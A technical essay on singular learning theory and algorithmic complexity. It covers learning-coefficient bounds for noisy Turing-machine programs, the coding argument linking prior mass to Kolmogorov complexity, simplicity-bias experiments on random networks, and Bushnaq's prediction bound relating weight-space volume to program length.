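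Murfet and Troiani make this precise by choosing a set J of misreadings that can occur and fixing the probabilities of all others at zero. Let d_J be the number of misreadings in J and λ_J the learning coefficient of this restricted model. If the program still gives the right answer on every input whenever a run contains at most C misreadings from J, then

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1))

They derive this from the Newton polyhedron, but it can also be shown directly. A wrong answer requires at least C + 1 allowed misreadings. If each has probability at most s, the probability of a wrong answer is at most a constant times s^(C+1), and H is at most a constant times s^(2(C+1)). H therefore stays below ε as long as s is below roughly ε^(1/(2(C+1))). Since d_J probabilities can vary freely in this range, the volume is at least about ε^(d_J/(2(C+1))).

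With C = 0, this is the usual limit of half the number of coordinates. The limit is half as large for a program that can correct any single misreading, and a quarter as large for one that can correct any three. This suggests that longer code can be more degenerate. Murfet and Troiani note that a machine with unused states could use them to correct errors, which would make its program longer and might lower λ.

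This argument doesn't extend to the full space of noisy codes. If the machine misreads the next state in its last step, no later step can correct the mistake, so when every misreading is possible, C is 0 and the bound is only d/2. The universal machine can also misread the instructions that carry out the correction. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about whether error correction lowers λ in the full space.

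Even in a restricted model, redundancy can raise λ when it involves storing extra copies of an instruction. Suppose a program keeps three copies of an instruction in separate entries and takes a majority vote. Misreading any two copies gives the wrong result, so the copies together contribute 3/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 for a single copy. Repeating a computation can instead lower λ. If the program reads a single copy three times and takes a vote, the wrong result requires two misreadings of that same copy, and the contribution drops to 1/4. Both results assume that the instructions for the vote are never misread.

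The detectA machine is a small example of error correction. Its 24 misreadings with no first-order effect form a set J for which C = 1, so λ_J is at most 24/4 = 6. This bound is far from exact. If the machine always reads the next state correctly for (blank, accept) and (B, accept), the other 22 misreading probabilities can take any values, so λ_J is at most 1.

### Separate control paths

Many programs use different instructions for different kinds of input. Suppose one set of instructions handles the inputs in group 1, another handles group 2, and a third sorts the inputs into the two groups. A single misreading in either of the first two sets can affect the output only on inputs in that set's own group. So if i belongs to the first set and j to the second, then for every input x at least one of gᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x) is zero, which makes the Hessian entry for i and j zero.

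Murfet and Troiani call the resulting pattern the geometric signature of control flow:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path 1** | can be non-zero | 0 | can be non-zero |
| **Path 2** | 0 | can be non-zero | can be non-zero |
| **Sorting** | can be non-zero | can be non-zero | can be non-zero |

The detectA machine is a simple example of this. If the input starts with A, the machine enters the accept state immediately, and the only single misreading that can make the answer wrong is the one with probability w₃. If the input starts with B, only the other five misreadings can do so. In the formula for H, w₃ therefore never appears in the same square as any of the other five probabilities.

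Inferring the program from the pattern is harder. Zeros in the Hessian show only that no input is sensitive to both misreadings, and they depend on which inputs are in the test. The inference also requires knowing which coordinates to group together, which is easy when someone wrote out the program but not when training produced it.

Separate paths don't necessarily lower λ, either. If we hold the sorting instructions fixed, the coefficients of the two paths add, as they do for separate modules in a network. The total could be higher or lower than the λ of a program that uses the same instructions for both groups. A program with shared instructions is likely to be shorter, and it may also have fewer harmful misreadings, in which case the shorter program would also have the lower λ.

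### Dependence on the universal machine

All these calculations depend on how the universal machine reads the code. If two entries match during a scan, the later one overrides the earlier one. The entry for blank comes before the entry for A in the code, and the entry for B comes after it. For this reason, moving left by mistake spoils BA in one way, but failing to move spoils it in two. Listing the entries in a different order could therefore change the influence functions without changing the program.

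Murfet and Troiani doubt that a Turing machine has a particular geometry independent of the universal machine that runs it. They think a program's internal structure depends on how it is executed as well as on its instructions. Their example is a universal machine that recognises a certain part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of computing it. The geometry for this machine contains no trace of the structure inside that part.

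A less extreme change can affect every program at once. Suppose a universal machine reads each instruction repeatedly until two readings agree. The probability of a misreading falls from w to about 3w², so every harmful syndrome requires twice as many bad samples and λ is halved for every program. The codes, and therefore their lengths, stay the same. If the machine double-checks only the instructions for one state, λ falls most for programs that rely heavily on that state, and the order of programs by λ may change.

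Kolmogorov complexity depends much less than λ on the choice of machine, because a simulator adds only a fixed length to any program. This argument fails for λ because running a program through a simulator can change how often the machine samples each instruction and whether it can recover from a misreading. The effect on λ can grow with the number of instructions, as it does for the machine that double-checks everything.

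Choices other than the universal machine can also affect the geometry. Murfet and Troiani derive their noise model by translating the machine into linear logic, a formal system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption. The translation determines how many independent samples a run needs. It isn't unique, and a different one could change the geometry. One could also specify the samples directly, without linear logic. H can also depend on the model's time limit, because a misreading can send a program that halts early when run correctly into a much longer run.

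Murfet and Troiani claim only to have found one way of turning programs into singularities that preserves some of the programs' structure. They expect that under most other ways of making programs continuous, the geometry would not be closely related to how a program works internally.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) bound a code length using λ. They study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each string the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits will print it. The code length is minus the logarithm of this probability. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the model, it is at most the model's free energy, which contains λ log n, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Switching to another universal machine for the distribution affects only the bounded term. But a different noise model for Turing machines can change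 λ itself, because it gives a different statistical model.

### Two algorithms for one function

Even with all these choices fixed, two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients. Murfet and Troiani point out that the posterior increasingly favours codes near the program with the lower coefficient, as it does for any two solutions that fit equally well.

Suppose two programs differ only in how they handle 20 instructions. In the first program, misreading any one of them once makes the answer wrong. The second reads each instruction three times and takes a majority vote, and we assume the voting is protected from errors. The first program's λ is higher by 1/4 per instruction, or 5 in total. With 10,000 examples, the difference in λ alone favours codes near the second program by a factor of 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, although both programs always give the same answers.

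Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. They argue that Bayesian inference can prefer programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". This differs from a preference for simple functions. It also differs from a preference for short programs, since the second program in the example needs extra instructions for its votes.

Their own pair of programs doesn't demonstrate such a preference. They compare the natural detectA machine with the one that Clift and colleagues found by sampling, but only for the misreading with probability w₂ in the table above. When all other misreadings have probability zero, both machines have H ≈ w₂²/6 and λ = 1/2.

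In the two-step test, the two machines are part of the same flat region. They have the same next state in all six entries, and both move right when they read B in reject. As we saw, these instructions are enough to guarantee the right answer. We can therefore turn one machine into the other by gradually changing the other instructions, and the answer stays right throughout. The bound λ ≤ 4 applies to both machines.

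The claim that the posterior can separate algorithms therefore depends on Watanabe's formula and on the fact that harmful misreadings can differ between programs. The claim holds for large n, but not always for small datasets. The most informative test of how λ relates to program length would compare a short program with a longer one that corrects its errors, with every instruction open to misreading. Murfet and Troiani leave that comparison open.

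## Does a large region of weights imply a short description?

The last two sections start from a program and bound λ at its code. Conversely, if a large share of weight space computes the same function f, then f has a short program. This is a theorem about volumes, and it carries over to λ only in part, because the size of a region also depends on the constant in the volume law.

### The coding argument

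Suppose a network with a fixed architecture answers yes or no to each input in a finite list, such as the 128 seven-bit strings. If each weight is stored in a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many weight settings, and we can choose a prior over them. The prior mass P(f) of a function f is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute f on every input in the list.

The following program computes f:

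1. Go through every setting of the weights, run the network on all the inputs, and write down the table of answers.
2. For each table, add up the prior probabilities of the settings that produce it.
3. Sort the tables from the most probable to the least probable.
4. Take table number r and look up the answer to the given input.

Only r depends on f. The prior masses add up to 1, so at most 1/P(f) functions can have a mass of P(f) or more, and r is at most 1/P(f). If we list all binary strings from the shortest upwards, the rth has at most log₂ r bits. Therefore

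K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + C

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the architecture, the prior, the list of inputs and the four steps. If one random setting in a million computes f, then f has a program of about 20 + C bits.

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives the argument for any computable map with finitely many inputs, so little of it is specific to neural networks. Instead of the rank r, the paper uses a Shannon–Fano–Elias code, which gives an item of probability P a code word of about −log₂ P bits.

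C can be large. "All strings of seven bits" is a short description, but 1,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels take about 24.6 million bits to write out, while their yes-or-no labels take only 1,000. The bound is then useless unless we treat the photographs as given and count only the extra bits the labels need.

### A short program that nobody would run

A network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output has 2,001 weights and biases. At 16 bits each, they have 2^32,016 possible settings, and the program above has to try all of them before it gives its first answer. The program still counts as short because K ignores running time, but the argument fails under the resource-limited version of K in *From SLT to AIT*.

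The program also need not resemble anything the network does. Suppose a trained network counts the ones in its input and checks whether there are more than three. The program for this function still sorts a huge list and reads off one entry, and the program for any other function the network can compute differs only in r. A researcher who learns that f has a large prior mass can therefore infer that a short program exists, but not how the trained network works.

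A faster program probably exists too. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns each whole number k into a setting of the weights, and that these settings behave like independent draws from the prior. The first k whose weights compute f will be around 1/P(f), so it takes about −log₂ P(f) bits to write down. The program generates the kth setting and runs the network once. It also doesn't need the list of inputs, which saves the 24.6 million bits. This argument assumes, without proof, that the generator has no flaw that matters for f. The kth setting may also compute f by a different method from the one that training found.

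### From volume to λ

A network that outputs probabilities almost never matches a given function exactly, so we need a tolerance. Consider the weights near a solution whose excess loss is below ε. Lau and colleagues take minus the logarithm of this region's share of the surrounding ball as the number of bits needed to specify the region. By the volume law with m = 1, the number is

λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c

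where c is now the constant for the share instead of the volume. With n examples, the usual choice is ε = 1/n, and the first term becomes λ log₂ n. For λ = 8 and n = 1,000, that is 8 × 9.97, or about 80 bits.

The same generator then finds weights in the region after about 1/(prior mass) attempts, so these weights can be described in λ log₂ n bits plus a constant. They compute a function whose loss on the data is nearly the same as that of f, but which can differ from f on inputs that never occur. A weaker form of the converse therefore holds at a solution with no remaining loss. If λ is low and the constant is small, some function that is hard to distinguish from f using n examples has a short description.

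The constant is often not small. Suppose all weights range from −1 to 1 and D is a multiple of the sum of squares of 16 or 20 of them, while the others are free:

| Solution | λ | λ log₂ n at n = 1,000 | −log₂ c | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = sum of 16 squares | 8 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| D = 1,000 × sum of 16 squares | 8 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| D = sum of 20 squares | 10 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

Making the valley 1,000 times as steep has the same effect as multiplying n by 1,000. It adds 80 bits to the constant and doesn't change λ. The steep solution with λ = 8 therefore occupies a smaller region than the shallow one with λ = 10 until n reaches about 83 billion. The constant also grows if the prior puts little probability near the solution. When the λ values of two solutions differ by only a few units, comparing λ alone can easily give the wrong order of description lengths.

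### Sending a model and its data

The choice ε = 1/n comes from the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by how well it helps to compress data. A sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with that model's probabilities. With a tolerance of ε, the model takes about λ log(1/ε) nats (1.44 bits each) to send, and the encoded data is about nε nats longer. The sum is smallest at ε = λ/n. For λ = 8 and n = 1,000, ignoring the constant, the sum is 67 bits there, compared with 81 at ε = 1/n. The difference stays the same as n grows.

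Urdshals and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for singular models. The sender and receiver share the architecture and a finite list of models, chosen so that every possible model is within ε of one on the list. Each listed model gets a code whose length is minus the logarithm of its share of weight space, so models that many weights approximate get short codes. With ε proportional to 1/n, the whole message is longer than the best possible encoding of the data by

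λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The proof assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the network can represent. λ is measured at the most degenerate weights that give the true distribution, which may not be the weights that training finds. The receiver also starts with the architecture, whereas a program for a universal machine would have to include it.

They also tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities rise during training, so the fit is weaker evidence than a comparison of equally trained networks would be.

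The absolute values of the estimates are in the hundreds, which is too low for a plausible code length. With λ = 500 and a billion examples, λ log₂ n is about 15,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes, which can't be enough to specify a language model. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the problems with current estimates. Either the estimates are far too low or the constant accounts for nearly all of the code length, or perhaps both.

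### The simplicity-bias bound

The coding argument can also serve as a limit on probability. Rearranged, it gives P(f) ≤ 2^(C − K(f)), so a function with no short program can't have a large prior mass. Since K is uncomputable and C is usually unknown, Dingle and colleagues propose a practical version:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b)

K̃ is a computable estimate of complexity. To calculate it, they write the output as a string of bits and count the distinct patterns that the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm finds in it. They average the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the logarithm of its length. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the largest K̃, which makes the bound at the most complex output equal to the average probability. They either set b to 0 or fit it to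 a small sample.

The step from the theorem to this formula is a conjecture, which Dingle and colleagues support with tests on systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading. For RNA strands of 55 letters, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. The estimate of a is 0.32, so ten more bits of complexity lower the upper limit on a shape's probability by a factor of about nine.

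They expect the bound to hold if the map has a short description, is nonlinear, and has many outputs but far more inputs. Its outputs also mustn't be mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compression algorithm.

The most important requirement is that the map itself has a short description. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits and kept only the signs of the results. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these probable outputs were no simpler than the rest. This is consistent with the coding argument because the matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe, which makes C far larger than the 32 bits needed to specify any output directly. When they instead built the matrix from shifted copies of one simple row, the probable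 outputs were simple.

An untrained network is more like the second matrix, since a few lines of code describe its architecture and its prior. This no longer holds if the prior is centred on the weights of an already trained network. Describing the prior then means describing those weights, and a function can have a large prior mass because of the earlier training.

### Random networks and Boolean functions

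In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested the bound on the network with 2,001 weights and biases described above, using ReLU units. This network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) yes-or-no functions of seven bits. The researchers drew between ten million and ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

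If all functions were equally probable, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has probability

P = 1/(r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r)

The most common function therefore comes up in about 1% of draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted the law with no free parameters. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample covers only the top ten orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation.

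All the functions with high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Functions also tended to be less probable when the shortest logical formula a standard algorithm could find for them was longer, and when their output changed more often after flipping one or two input bits. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on one compression algorithm. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution or from Gaussians of different widths made very little difference.

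By the coding argument, a function with probability 10⁻⁸ has a program of at most 27 + C bits. Here C is the length of a program that builds this network and sorts its functions, which would probably be at least a few hundred bits in any ordinary programming language. The function's full table of answers has only 128 bits, so the theorem gives no useful bound for functions this small. The experiment is evidence that the pattern holds even so. The bound is more informative for larger sets of inputs, but direct counting is impossible for them. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation for a convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler by one of their measures.

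These experiments measure volume and provide little information about λ. Each yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the network's output is above a threshold. If no output is exactly at the threshold, sufficiently small changes to the weights leave every answer the same. For a loss that counts wrong answers, the volume therefore stops shrinking once ε is small enough, so the exponent λ is zero for every function. The 39 orders of magnitude come entirely from differences in the constant. A loss based on probabilities gives other values of λ, but nobody has compared those values with the prior masses in this experiment.

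Prior mass affects which function training finds only if training is more likely to reach large regions. A Bayesian learner rules out the functions that don't fit its examples and gives the rest probabilities proportional to their prior masses. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, using two variants of gradient descent, and compared how often each function appeared with its approximate probability under this Bayesian rule. They found close agreement, with some scatter. They call the results promising and say the question needs much more work.

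### Large initial weights weaken the bias

ReLU networks are poorly suited to testing whether the bias matters, because the bias hardly changes with the size of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged. In a tanh network, by contrast, large weights give most units outputs close to 1 or −1, and each layer can amplify small differences between inputs. After several layers, similar inputs may produce unrelated outputs, which physicists call a chaotic regime.

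*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) used this to vary the bias. The experiment took tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven input bits, and drew 100 million settings of the weights at each of several scales σ from 1 to 8. Here σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, apart from a standard adjustment for layer width.

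At σ = 1 the probabilities resembled those of a ReLU network. At σ = 8 the bias was weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Zipf's law gives a ratio of about 4 × 10^36 for the most common function in the ReLU network.

A factor of 10^25 is still too small, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel. A function with K = 20 is then 2^60 times as probable as one with K = 80, but there are 2^60 times as many functions with K = 80, so a random draw is equally likely to land at either level. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ = 1. At σ = 8 the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, and nearly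 all draws are complex. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), states that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. That is strong wording, since the curve is only nearly flat, and under one estimate of complexity.

The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. On simple targets, the network with σ = 8 made many more errors than the network with σ = 1, and it typically learned functions more complex than the target. The network with σ = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones.

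The scale of the initial weights has no effect on λ. As long as the prior density is positive and finite near a solution, widening the prior changes only the constant in the volume law. So two networks with the same architecture and the same λ at every solution can have very different biases toward simple functions before training, and in this experiment the difference also appeared in the functions they learned.

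### Why some simple functions are rare

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but sets no minimum probability for a simple one, which can even have zero prior mass. For example, parity has a very short program, but a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't compute it with any weights.

On a universal machine fed with random bits, by contrast, a string whose shortest program is K bits long has a probability of at least 2^(−K), because that program alone comes up with probability 2^(−K). Levin proved that the string's probability is at most a constant factor higher. Weights aren't programs for a universal machine, so this lower limit doesn't carry over to networks, and any guarantee for simple functions would need a separate argument that turns programs into weights. Outputs of computable maps often have probabilities far below this limit.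 *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* even treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias.

Rare simple functions can't have much prior mass between them, however. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it must be. For networks, suppose the weights form a string of N bits and all such strings are equally likely. Then 2^N · P(f) strings compute f. To specify one of them, we can give the program for f and the string's position in the list of settings that compute f. Apart from a fixed overhead, this takes

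K(f) + N − log₂(1/P(f)) bits

Let g be the number of bits by which log₂(1/P(f)) exceeds K(f). Every weight setting that computes f then has a description about g bits shorter than the bit string that encodes the setting. A fraction of at most about 2^(−g) of all strings can be compressed that much. So the functions for which g is at least 30 have a combined prior mass of at most about one in a billion, times a factor for the overhead.

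Parity is probably a function of this kind in the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled. Flipping any one input bit changes the parity, and they found that random weights rarely produce functions this sensitive to their inputs. One way for a network to compute parity is to count the ones, using nearly equal weights on all seven inputs and evenly spaced thresholds in the hidden units. The leading digits of those weights repeat, so the weights are compressible, and random draws seldom produce such a pattern.

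## Does a short program guarantee a large region of weights?

The coding argument leaves room for simple functions that random weights hardly ever produce. To rule these out, one would have to start from a short program, turn it into weights, and show that many other settings of the weights do the same job. Lucius Bushnaq attempts this in *From SLT to AIT* (September 2025), but he proves only part of it. His theorem is that a Bayesian learner predicts almost as well as any solution that occupies a large region, even on inputs unlike its earlier examples. That a short program always has a large region is a conjecture, and he thinks it is false for some architectures. (The essay replaces a sketch from February 2025, which Bushnaq says contains many mistakes.)

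### Short programs on a universal machine

For programs, it is easy to show that a short solution occupies a large share of the space. Suppose every string of T bits is an equally likely program. If the shortest program for a job has C bits, at least 2^(−C) of the strings do the job, because the machine never reads the other T − C bits and they can take any value. Shorter programs therefore get more probability, even though every string is equally likely.

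A large share limits prediction error. The learner receives one input at a time and predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging the predictions of all the programs. It is then given the true label and reweights the programs by Bayes' rule. Its loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit.

Multiply all the learner's predictions together, and the result is the average, over the prior, of the probability that each program gave to the whole sequence of labels. This average is at least 2^(−C) times the probability that the good program gave. Taking logarithms,

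total loss of the learner ≤ C + total loss of the program

If C is 1,000 and the program is always right, the learner's total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long it runs. It can therefore give the true label a probability below one half at most 1,000 times. This holds regardless of where the inputs come from.

No one can run every program to the end, so Bushnaq limits the machine to s squares of working tape and t steps. Within these limits, a program's running time and memory use don't affect the bound. The limits raise the bound only when the best program doesn't fit within them. Suppose a perfect 1,000-bit program is too slow, but a fast 5,000-bit approximation loses 0.01 bits per example. Over a million examples, the bound is then 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 bits instead of 1,000. Moving to another universal machine adds the length of a simulator to the program, raises the time needed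 from t to the order of t log t, and increases the space by a constant factor.

### From programs to weights

The theorem for networks replaces the sum over programs with an integral over weights. The prior is uniform over a cube, with each of the D weights between −L/2 and L/2. Pick any setting w* in the cube and any tolerance ε. Let R be the set of weights whose log₂-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε, for both labels and on every possible input. Write C(w*, ε) for −log₂ of R's share of the cube. Then after any number N of examples,

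total loss of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total loss of w*

The proof has the same two steps as before. First, the learner's total loss is −log₂ of an average over the whole cube, and discarding everything outside R can only lower that average. Second, inside R, each setting's loss is at most ε bits per example higher than that of w*.

Bushnaq's result has no hidden constants. He assumes yes-or-no labels, each depending only on its own input, and expects the same proof to work for Gaussian priors and for predicting the next word in a text. The inputs can come in any order and from any source, whereas Watanabe's theorems assume independent draws from one distribution.

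Bushnaq's example of a change in distribution is a network that learns to classify animals photographed outdoors and must then classify animals photographed indoors. Suppose C is 500 bits at ε = 0.001, and some w* labels both kinds of picture perfectly. Over 9,000 outdoor pictures followed by 1,000 indoor ones, the learner loses at most 510 bits. The bound applies only to the total, so if the outdoor pictures don't determine how to label indoor ones, most of the 510 bits could be lost on the last 1,000 pictures. That is about half a bit per picture, compared with one bit for a coin flip. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that learning to classify outdoor pictures prepares the network for indoor ones.

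This generality can make C large, because R contains only weights that agree with w* on every input that could ever occur. Take a model with one weight that gives the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If x stays between −1 and 1, w can move by about 0.7ε. If x can reach 1,000, w can move only a thousandth as far, which adds about ten bits to C. If x has no limit, no other weight agrees with w* everywhere, and C is infinite. Bushnaq therefore suggests leaving out inputs that one is confident will never appear, such as images above a certain brightness.

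C is closer to program length than λ is in one respect, because C and K(f) both depend on every input. For example, a ReLU unit that is idle on the training data but would fire on other inputs adds nothing to λ but can add to C.

### Where λ comes in

Bushnaq asks whether C(w*, ε) grows like λ′ · log₂(1/ε) for small ε, where λ′ is some analogue of the learning coefficient. He leaves this open, but we can work out a simple case. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, all of them occur in the training data, and w* gives the true probabilities, none of which is 0 or 1. Then D(w) is roughly an average of squared differences in log-probability. Keeping every difference below ε is therefore roughly the same as keeping D below ε², so R is about as large as V(ε²), and λ′ = 2λ.

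With ε = 1/N, the bound on the excess loss is then about 2λ log₂ N. For λ = 8 and N = 1,000 that is 160 bits, twice the 80 bits that the volume law gives at the same N. The doubling comes from counting every difference from w* as a loss, when with independent examples the gains and losses mostly cancel. If some possible inputs are missing from the training data, λ′ can be higher still. Bushnaq likewise expects C to be at least as large as the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory. (One copy of the essay has "smaller" at this point, which is a slip, since a stricter condition leaves less volume.)

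### Does the proof survive degeneracy?

Murfet raised a serious objection in the comments on the February sketch. When the hypotheses form a list, the learner's excess loss is at most −log of the true hypothesis's prior weight. Marcus Hutter extends this bound to continuous models by replacing the sum over hypotheses with an integral, which he evaluates with a Laplace approximation. The approximation treats the posterior near the true weights as a bell curve whose widths depend on the Fisher information matrix. The resulting bound contains (d/2) log n and half the logarithm of the matrix's determinant.

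The determinant can be zero at a degenerate solution, which makes the formula undefined. For example, if there are two weights and D = w₁², the bell curve would be infinitely wide in the w₂ direction. Murfet pointed out that the leading term of the correct replacement is λ log n.

Murfet also argued that Kolmogorov complexity, K, enters Solomonoff's theory through the choice of prior. In a continuous model, the prior affects only terms that stay bounded as n grows, whereas λ multiplies log n. He therefore saw no automatic link between K and λ, and thought K was central to Solomonoff induction because that theory uses a countable list of hypotheses.

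The September essay answers the technical objection. Its proof discards part of the integral instead of approximating it, which is valid however degenerate the solution is. The essay doesn't settle the broader point, because its theorem relates volume to prediction error and does not involve programs. Bushnaq replied to Murfet that K can come from the architecture instead of the prior. If a network can simulate a universal machine, and part of its weights hold the program, then drawing weights at random amounts to drawing a program at random.

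### Writing a program into a network

To make this precise, Bushnaq conjectures that for any program within the limits on time and memory,

total loss of the learner ≤ length of the program + cost of the machine + Nε + total loss of the program

where the cost of the machine is the number of bits needed to specify the universal machine in the network's weights. This would follow from the theorem if the weights that imitate a K-bit program always had a share of at least 2^(−K), apart from that fixed cost.

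He calls the conjecture "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and he doubts that random polynomials behave like random programs. He thinks the conjecture might hold for networks that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, or transformers that write out intermediate steps.

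*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes one way to build such a simulation. A transformer applies the same block of weights repeatedly. Each position in its context acts as a square of tape, and the context grows by one position per step. One unit marks the tape head's position, and others hold the machine's state. Two attention heads fetch the states of the neighbouring squares, and the rest of the block computes the next move. Every step and position uses the same weights, so longer runs and more tape need no additional ones.

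The simulator itself may take fairly few bits to specify. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a recurrent network of 54 units that simulates a universal machine with the help of a growing memory. Those units have 54² = 2,916 possible connections. If each weight had to be accurate to 8 bits, specifying them all would take about 23,000 bits, whatever the program. If small errors in the weights added up from step to step, a run of a million steps would require about 20 more bits of precision per weight, or another 58,000 bits in total. A network can avoid needing this extra precision by rounding its state back to exact symbols after each step.

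The program is the harder part. Suppose the network stores each bit of the program in the sign of one weight. Half of the possible values of that weight are then acceptable, so storing K bits leaves a fraction 2^(−K) of the weight settings acceptable, exactly as the conjecture requires. But a network large enough for long programs has many weights that a short program doesn't use, and these must not disrupt the network's output, whatever their values. Bushnaq's own attempt had trouble with this requirement.

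A rough calculation shows how little prior mass such weights can have. Suppose a spare ReLU unit has 100 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and its weights and bias are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit stays off for every combination of inputs only if its bias is negative and larger in size than the sum of its positive weights, which has a probability of about 2^(−80). The unit adds nothing to λ, since small changes leave it off, but keeping it off reduces the prior mass by about 80 bits. This reduction depends heavily on the design. If only one of the 100 inputs is ever on at a time, the probability rises to 1 in 101, a reduction of about 7 bits.

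Bushnaq reports that his constructions for transformers kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 10, a 100-bit program would be guaranteed a share of only 2^(−1,000), the same as a 1,000-bit program under the conjecture. Ranking functions by prior mass could then give a very different order from ranking them by K. He doesn't know whether a cleverer simulation would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property. He had not announced a proof in any post published by August 2026.

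Even a proof that a short program guarantees a large region of weights would not tie λ to program length, because networks that run the same program can store its bits differently. If a circuit reads only the sign of each stored weight, small changes to that weight have no effect, so the program's bits add nothing to λ. The bits affect only the constant in the volume law, and λ depends only on the circuits that read and run the program. If the network instead needs an exact value for each stored bit, and D rises quadratically as the weight moves away from that value, each bit adds 1/2 to λ.

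Which programs count as short still depends on the choice of universal machine. According to Musat, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes to make this less arbitrary by measuring the length of programs that can use all the information already available.

### Small weights and random weights

Musat does prove a close link between programs and weights, but for the size of the weights instead of their volume. In his looped transformers, every weight is a multiple of a smallest step, up to a fixed maximum. If we count a network's size in those steps, the smallest network that computes f has a size of about

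K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm arises because a non-zero weight carries information by its position. In a network with about as many units as non-zero weights, stating which unit each weight comes from takes roughly log₂ K bits.

At ordinary program sizes, the number of non-zero weights is still far from the limit. Going by the limit, a program of a million bits would correspond to about 50,000 non-zero weights, but with the matrix that Musat chooses in the proof, the number is about 375,000, in a matrix with 6.3 million entries.

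The smallest weights also needn't lie in the largest region. Suppose each entry of that matrix is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. In Musat's reading circuit, −1 works as well as 0, but a random draw gets the whole matrix right with a probability of about 2^(−4,000,000). A matrix with one entry per bit of the program has more non-zero weights, but its probability is much higher, at about 2^(−1,100,000). So the storage method that keeps the weights smallest has much less prior mass. Both probabilities are lower still once we count the connections that must be absent elsewhere in the network.

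Musat also studied random weights, drawn independently from one distribution, in the limit of very wide networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as width increases, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network never produces any output, presumably because a few scattered connections hardly ever form a path to the output. Musat calls these results partial, and they leave open whether the first kind of distribution still favours short programs in some other way.

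*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a different model, a machine made of many layers. As the number of layers grows, the distribution of the machine's outputs first approaches algorithmic probability (also called the Solomonoff distribution). With still more layers, the distribution collapses onto the constants true and false. If real networks behaved this way, short programs would occupy large regions of weights only over a limited range of depths.

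### Is the bound useful at realistic sizes?

For yes-or-no labels, guessing gives a loss of one bit per example, so Bushnaq's theorem is informative only if C + Nε is well below N. For a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training pictures, C must be under 50,000 bits, or 0.005 bits per weight. The bound is useless for this network unless it is highly degenerate.

By contrast, for a language model with a billion weights trained on a trillion words, at 16 bits per weight, C is only 16 billion bits, or 0.016 bits per word. The bound is then informative even without degeneracy or a short program. Nobody seems to have measured C for a real network. Bushnaq lists this as an open problem, along with whether the sampling methods used for λ would work for C.

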